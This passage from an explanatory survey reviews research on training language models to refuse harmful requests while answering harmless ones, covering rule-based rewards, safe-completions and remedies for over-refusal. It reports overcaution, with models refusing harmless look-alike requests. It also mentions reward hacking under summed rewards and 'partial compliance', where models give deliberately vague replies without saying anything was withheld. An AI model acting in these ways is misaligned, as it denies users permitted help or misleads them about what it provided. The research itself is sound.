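| Hard refusal | Advice on committing a crime | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help |
| Soft refusal | A message expressing a wish to self-harm | An apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state and declines to give methods |
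| Comply | Summarising a news report about a crime | A full and helpful answer |

The small questions are *propositions*, statements about a reply that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses inability to comply" and "criticises the user's request or values". A grader, which is itself a language model, reads the reply along with a few worked examples, and the method uses the probability that it answers "yes" to each proposition. The method multiplies these probabilities to estimate how likely the reply is to belong to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". Together, the probabilities and class estimates give each reply between 18 and 23 numbers, or features, depending on the response type.

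Breaking the policy up this way helps because language models judge one narrow statement more accurately than a whole policy. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to refine the graders' instructions. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of statements correctly, while the three smaller ones managed 74.8%, 68% and 43.8%, the last of which is worse than chance. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, apparently because those graders mainly encouraged refusal. Today's small models are far more capable, so a grader probably no longer needs to be so large.

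The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from an ordinary reward model that has learned only from judgements of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where φ_i is a feature and w_i its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. The policy itself supplies the ranking, so no person has to compare the replies. For every pair in which one reply should rank higher, the loss is

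$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big).$$

It is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Here is an invented case in which the helpfulness model prefers the forbidden content:

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Weighted features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
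| Forbidden content | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The weighted features bring all the losses to zero; without them, the loss for the polite refusal against the forbidden content would be 3. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. If the policy changes, a developer can rewrite a proposition and refit, whereas human feedback might require collecting new labels.

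The loss stops widening the gap between two replies once the better one leads by a set minimum, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening it when raters agree. The minimum is the same for every pair, whether the worse reply is slightly rude or seriously harmful, so the method records which reply is better but not by how much. The balance between caution and helpfulness also depends on other choices. For instance, when Mu and colleagues changed the training ratio of requests the model should refuse to those it should answer, the model gained safety at the expense of helpfulness, or the reverse.

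They compared three large models trained with PPO. The first learned from helpfulness data alone, the second also from human safety rankings (with the repaired data), and the third from the rule-based reward. Researchers who knew the policy well judged replies to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. For the last column, an automatic grader judged replies to 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

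| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 | WildChat: no forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The rule-based reward clearly had a higher F1 than human feedback. Its 1.3-point lead over helpfulness-only training could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

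F1 also makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it was. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. If all the forbidden content came in reply to those 70, the helpfulness-only model produced it for about 32% of them and the rule-based model for about 14%. The models fall in the same order in the WildChat column, where the rule-based model produced forbidden content about once in 25 unsafe requests and the human-feedback model about once in 550. A developer who considers a harmful reply far worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model, despite its lower F1.

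The rules can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. Adding them to the reward model fitted to human safety rankings reduced needless refusals by 16 points in a medium-sized model.

Later work extends the approach to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *RUBAS* (2026) scores an agent's whole run against a rubric and subtracts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, because a model might otherwise learn to meet the safety criteria simply by skipping its reasoning. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a program checks whether the agent stayed within its permissions, so the reward needs no judge. Under restricted permissions, the trained agent completed its task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training on task success alone. It also used extra resources when its permissions allowed.

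### Safe-completions

Sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse works badly when the same information has good and bad uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse. It answered one neutrally worded technical question in full, but refused outright to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the possible harm came from the content of the answer.

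OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer. Training begins with supervised examples. A reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant policy, consults the policy and replies. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on the reasoning and the reply, after a judge model has filtered out unsafe ones. The examples teach three modes:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
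- a *safe-completion*, which gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it;
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model can't help and offers an alternative.

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the reply's helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

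$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A reply scores 1 for safety if it follows the policy, 0 if the violation is severe or definite, and in between if it is minor or borderline. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and a clear reason for declining.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft but not a working guide. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

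| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working detail | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| General explanation, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

The general explanation receives more than three times as much reward as either alternative. A reward that only checked whether the model had refused would have counted it as a failure or as full compliance. OpenAI changed the policy along with the reward. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

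Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two models, built much like OpenAI's o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, data and general ability as well as safety training. In both comparisons, a reasoning model graded four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the added failures were mostly less serious. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

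The safe replies also became more helpful. On malicious requests, the controlled pair differed by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gap comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a 2. The gap therefore partly measures whether training produced the intended style of refusal.

Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all of which concerned illegal activity. They judged for themselves what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

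| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other of its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The safe-completion models' failures were also less serious. Reviewers rated a third fewer replies clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison, and half as many in the comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of the unsafe replies to those prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

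The controlled results are good evidence that the change in training helped. They don't show how much of the gain came from multiplying the two scores, because the supervised examples, the policy and the treatment of minor violations also changed.

### When general information is still too much

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the car-theft example's assumption that a general reply is nearly always safe. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. They then sorted 20 models' replies to the ambiguous requests by how the models handled them.

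Replies that stayed on the original subject but kept to generalities were often unsafe, because they could still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. For the question about keyless cars, explaining how an owner can prevent theft would be safer than vaguely describing how thieves work.

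Uppaal and colleagues multiplied helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI does, but counted every unsafe reply as 0. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the mean over all the models was 0.42. A perfect average is not possible because a safe reply to a malicious request can give little help. On the ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. Models lost most of their points on these requests by giving unsafe replies, and very few by giving safe but less useful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the replies, including its own, which may have affected the ranking.

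### Why harmless look-alikes get refused

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if every training label is right. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains this through *gradients*, the changes to a model's weights that each training example produces. Different harmful requests produce similar changes, partly because their target replies are so alike, and these changes add up along a few directions. Harmless requests that sound dangerous lie close enough to these directions that the model learns to refuse them too.

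For such a request x, let m measure how much the model prefers refusing to answering:

$$m = \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log \pi(\text{answer} \mid x).$$

One small update on a batch of harmful requests changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}} \cdot \bar g \;-\; g_{\text{answer}} \cdot \bar g\big),$$

where η is the learning rate, ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful batch, and the other two are the gradients that training on a refusal of x or on an answer to x would produce. The dot products measure how far two gradients point the same way. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, each update raises m by 0.3η. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients did resemble the gradients for refusing harmless look-alikes more than those for answering them. They had little in common with the gradients for plainly harmless requests.

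Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL, finds the ten directions that best describe the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients of the look-alikes. It also adds a loss term that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful requests and look-alikes apart. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 72% with the gradient change alone, 69% with the loss term alone, and 77% with both. These results support the explanation only indirectly, since GOAL leaves the pull from the harmful examples in place and changes only how the model learns from the look-alikes.

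Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, offer evidence that training on repetitive refusals contributes to models refusing harmless requests. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 unsafe requests, and varied only the replies to the unsafe ones. Some replies gave a reason after a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", while others gave only the reason. A Llama model trained on the first kind refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on the second kind gave instructions. Reasons specific to the request worked better than generic ones.

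### Training on both sides of the boundary

Developers can also show a model directly which requests to refuse and which to answer. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse to write manipulative political messages but still answer factual questions about politics. Training it only on requests it should refuse raised its refusal rate on the target requests from 9% to 85%. But it also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, from 2% to 74%.

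They then built pairs of requests on the same subject, one manipulative and one legitimate. They added about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to the training data and penalised any drift from the original model's replies to them. This table shows the results alongside those of the two previous studies. The test sets differ, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and training | Harmful requests declined or handled safely | Harmless look-alikes answered |
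|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B: stock refusal and reason | 98% | 39% |
| The same: reason only | 94% | 71% |
| The same: reason that names the request | 95% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat: before further training | 96% | 26% |
| The same: ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 66% |
| The same: GOAL | 96% | 77% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B: no legitimate twins | 92% | 67% |
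| The same: with legitimate twins | 88% | 96% |

In the table rows from Chen and colleagues, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset that included 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. GOAL, a more elaborate method, added a further improvement about a quarter as large. On another model, Gemma-7B-it, the same fine-tuning lowered the share of look-alikes that the model answered from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%.

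Training on harmless look-alikes of harmful requests reduced needless refusals by about 29 per hundred harmless requests, but it also reduced correct refusals by about 4 per hundred harmful ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, this is worthwhile as long as letting a harmful request through is less than seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If the harmless look-alikes are ten times as common, the limit rises to about seventy times. The experiment covered one model and one subject, and used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

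Reinforcement learning can reward a model's reasoning separately from its answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that safety-trained models often decide first and use their reasoning as a "rubber stamp". They wanted the model to think through what a harmful reading of a request would involve before it settled on an answer. On harmful requests, they therefore reward the reasoning for being harmful, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. On harmless requests, they reward helpfulness.

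When the researchers added the two rewards together for the whole reply, the reasoning kept growing more harmful, including on harmless requests, where the answers became less helpful. When they skipped replies whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful. The final version gives the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separate advantages, so that each reward affects only its own part of the reply.

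A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had a combined score of 0.930 for safety on harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones, compared with 0.892 when only the safety of the answer was rewarded. The combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. A model with 100% on one measure and 80% on the other would get 0.906, more than a model with 90% on both. The method also deliberately produces harmful text in the model's reasoning, which a developer would have to hide from users.

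The order of training also matters. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept most of their safety. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness. This result is a reason to reward both at once, as Rule Based Rewards and safe-completions do.

### Blind spots in the policy and the grader

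Even a grader that applies a policy perfectly will reward responses with flaws the policy overlooks. If a rule required a crisis hotline in replies about self-harm but didn't require one that serves the user's country, the grader would repeat the raters' mistake of rewarding the US number for users elsewhere. Ready-made graders also have gaps. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, covers elections only where a text gives false information about voting systems, so it would pass a manipulative message without such falsehoods.

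Testing a model with the same grader used in training hides these gaps. Mu and colleagues' automatic evaluation reused the propositions from training, so they added human judgements and an outside classifier, Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of the rule-based model's WildChat replies safe, close to the 96.0% from their own grader. But the human judges were researchers on the project who knew the policy well and would tend to share its assumptions.

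Yuan and colleagues have a better reply to the objection. Neither their outside reviewers nor the model that graded severity was given the policy, yet both favoured safe-completions, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from pleasing the grader. This evidence is weaker on specialised subjects such as biology, where a general reviewer may not recognise a dangerous detail.

### Arbitrary scales

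The product of helpfulness and safety depends on how a developer turns judgements into numbers, and that choice can change which response scores higher. In the car-theft example, the bare refusal beat the full guide by only 0.2 to 0.19. Suppose a grader rates helpfulness from 1 to 4, giving a bare refusal 1 and a full guide 4, and their safety scores are 1 and 0.2. If the developer divides the helpfulness ratings by 4, the refusal wins by 0.25 to 0.2. If the developer instead rescales them to run from 0 to 1, the refusal's product falls to 0 and the guide wins with 0.2.

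The product also can't fall below 0, so a dangerous reply scores no lower than a useless one. If a model is unsure whether the grader will rate a full answer safe (1) or a severe violation (0), and the chance of "safe" is p, the full answer earns 0.95p on average. When the best alternative is a general explanation that earns 0.665, the full answer earns more on average only if p is above 70%. When the best alternative is a bare refusal that earns 0.2, the threshold drops to 21%. A developer could raise that threshold by subtracting a penalty for severe violations, much as penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing.

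Both problems matter most when no good partial reply exists. When one does, it scores much higher than the alternatives on any reasonable scale. Multiplying the scores also has an advantage over adding them, because scoring helpfulness out of 10 instead of 1 can change how replies rank by sum but not by product.

When rewards are added together, the scale of each one matters a great deal. When Mu and colleagues set their weights by hand instead of fitting them, only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style with weights between −1 and 1, compared with 67.5% with weights ten times as large. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure with fixed weighted sums, in which the total reward rose while accuracy fell because the model gained reward for format and length.

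Other fields use similar remedies. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks items for a recommendation system, puts each objective on a common scale within a group of candidates and then takes a weighted geometric mean. Because this mean multiplies the scores, a high score on one objective can't easily make up for a low score on another, though the method doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps safety and helpfulness as separate measures and optimises one under a constraint on the other. The developer still has to choose the limit, but a limit such as "at most one unsafe reply in a thousand" is easier to discuss than a weight.

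### Partial answers that add up

Several replies can each be acceptable but together reveal too much. The risk of an unsafe reply also grows with the number of replies. If one general answer in twenty is unsafe, and these errors are independent, a user who receives ten general answers has about a 40% chance of getting at least one that is unsafe. A model that refused to discuss the subject at all would avoid both problems, but would also turn away everyone with a legitimate question.

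A grader can score each reply in light of the earlier conversation, penalizing a tenth answer for what it adds to the previous nine. This doesn't help when a user gathers information in separate conversations or from other sources. The safe-completion models' failures were less harmful, which partly answers the objection. But OpenAI scored replies individually in both of its comparisons, so it didn't measure what a user could learn by combining them.

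Partial answers can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything was withheld. Users may have liked it partly because they didn't notice they were being refused. A person who mistakes a vague reply for the model's best answer is worse off than one who is told that details are missing and can look elsewhere. OpenAI's helpfulness score rewards transparent refusals, which should discourage this, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how often safe-completions mention what they leave out.

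### How current models decline

Like OpenAI, Anthropic reports rewarding helpfulness within the limits of its policy. According to Yuan and colleagues, its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes training that favors the more helpful of the replies the policy allows, without explicitly multiplying two scores.

Later models still decline in different ways. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) asked models to write persuasive paragraphs in support of false claims. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused directly, but in 64% of the paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. A test that counted only replies such as "I can't help with that" would record it as almost fully compliant. In a separate task in the same study, a persuasion game, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round.
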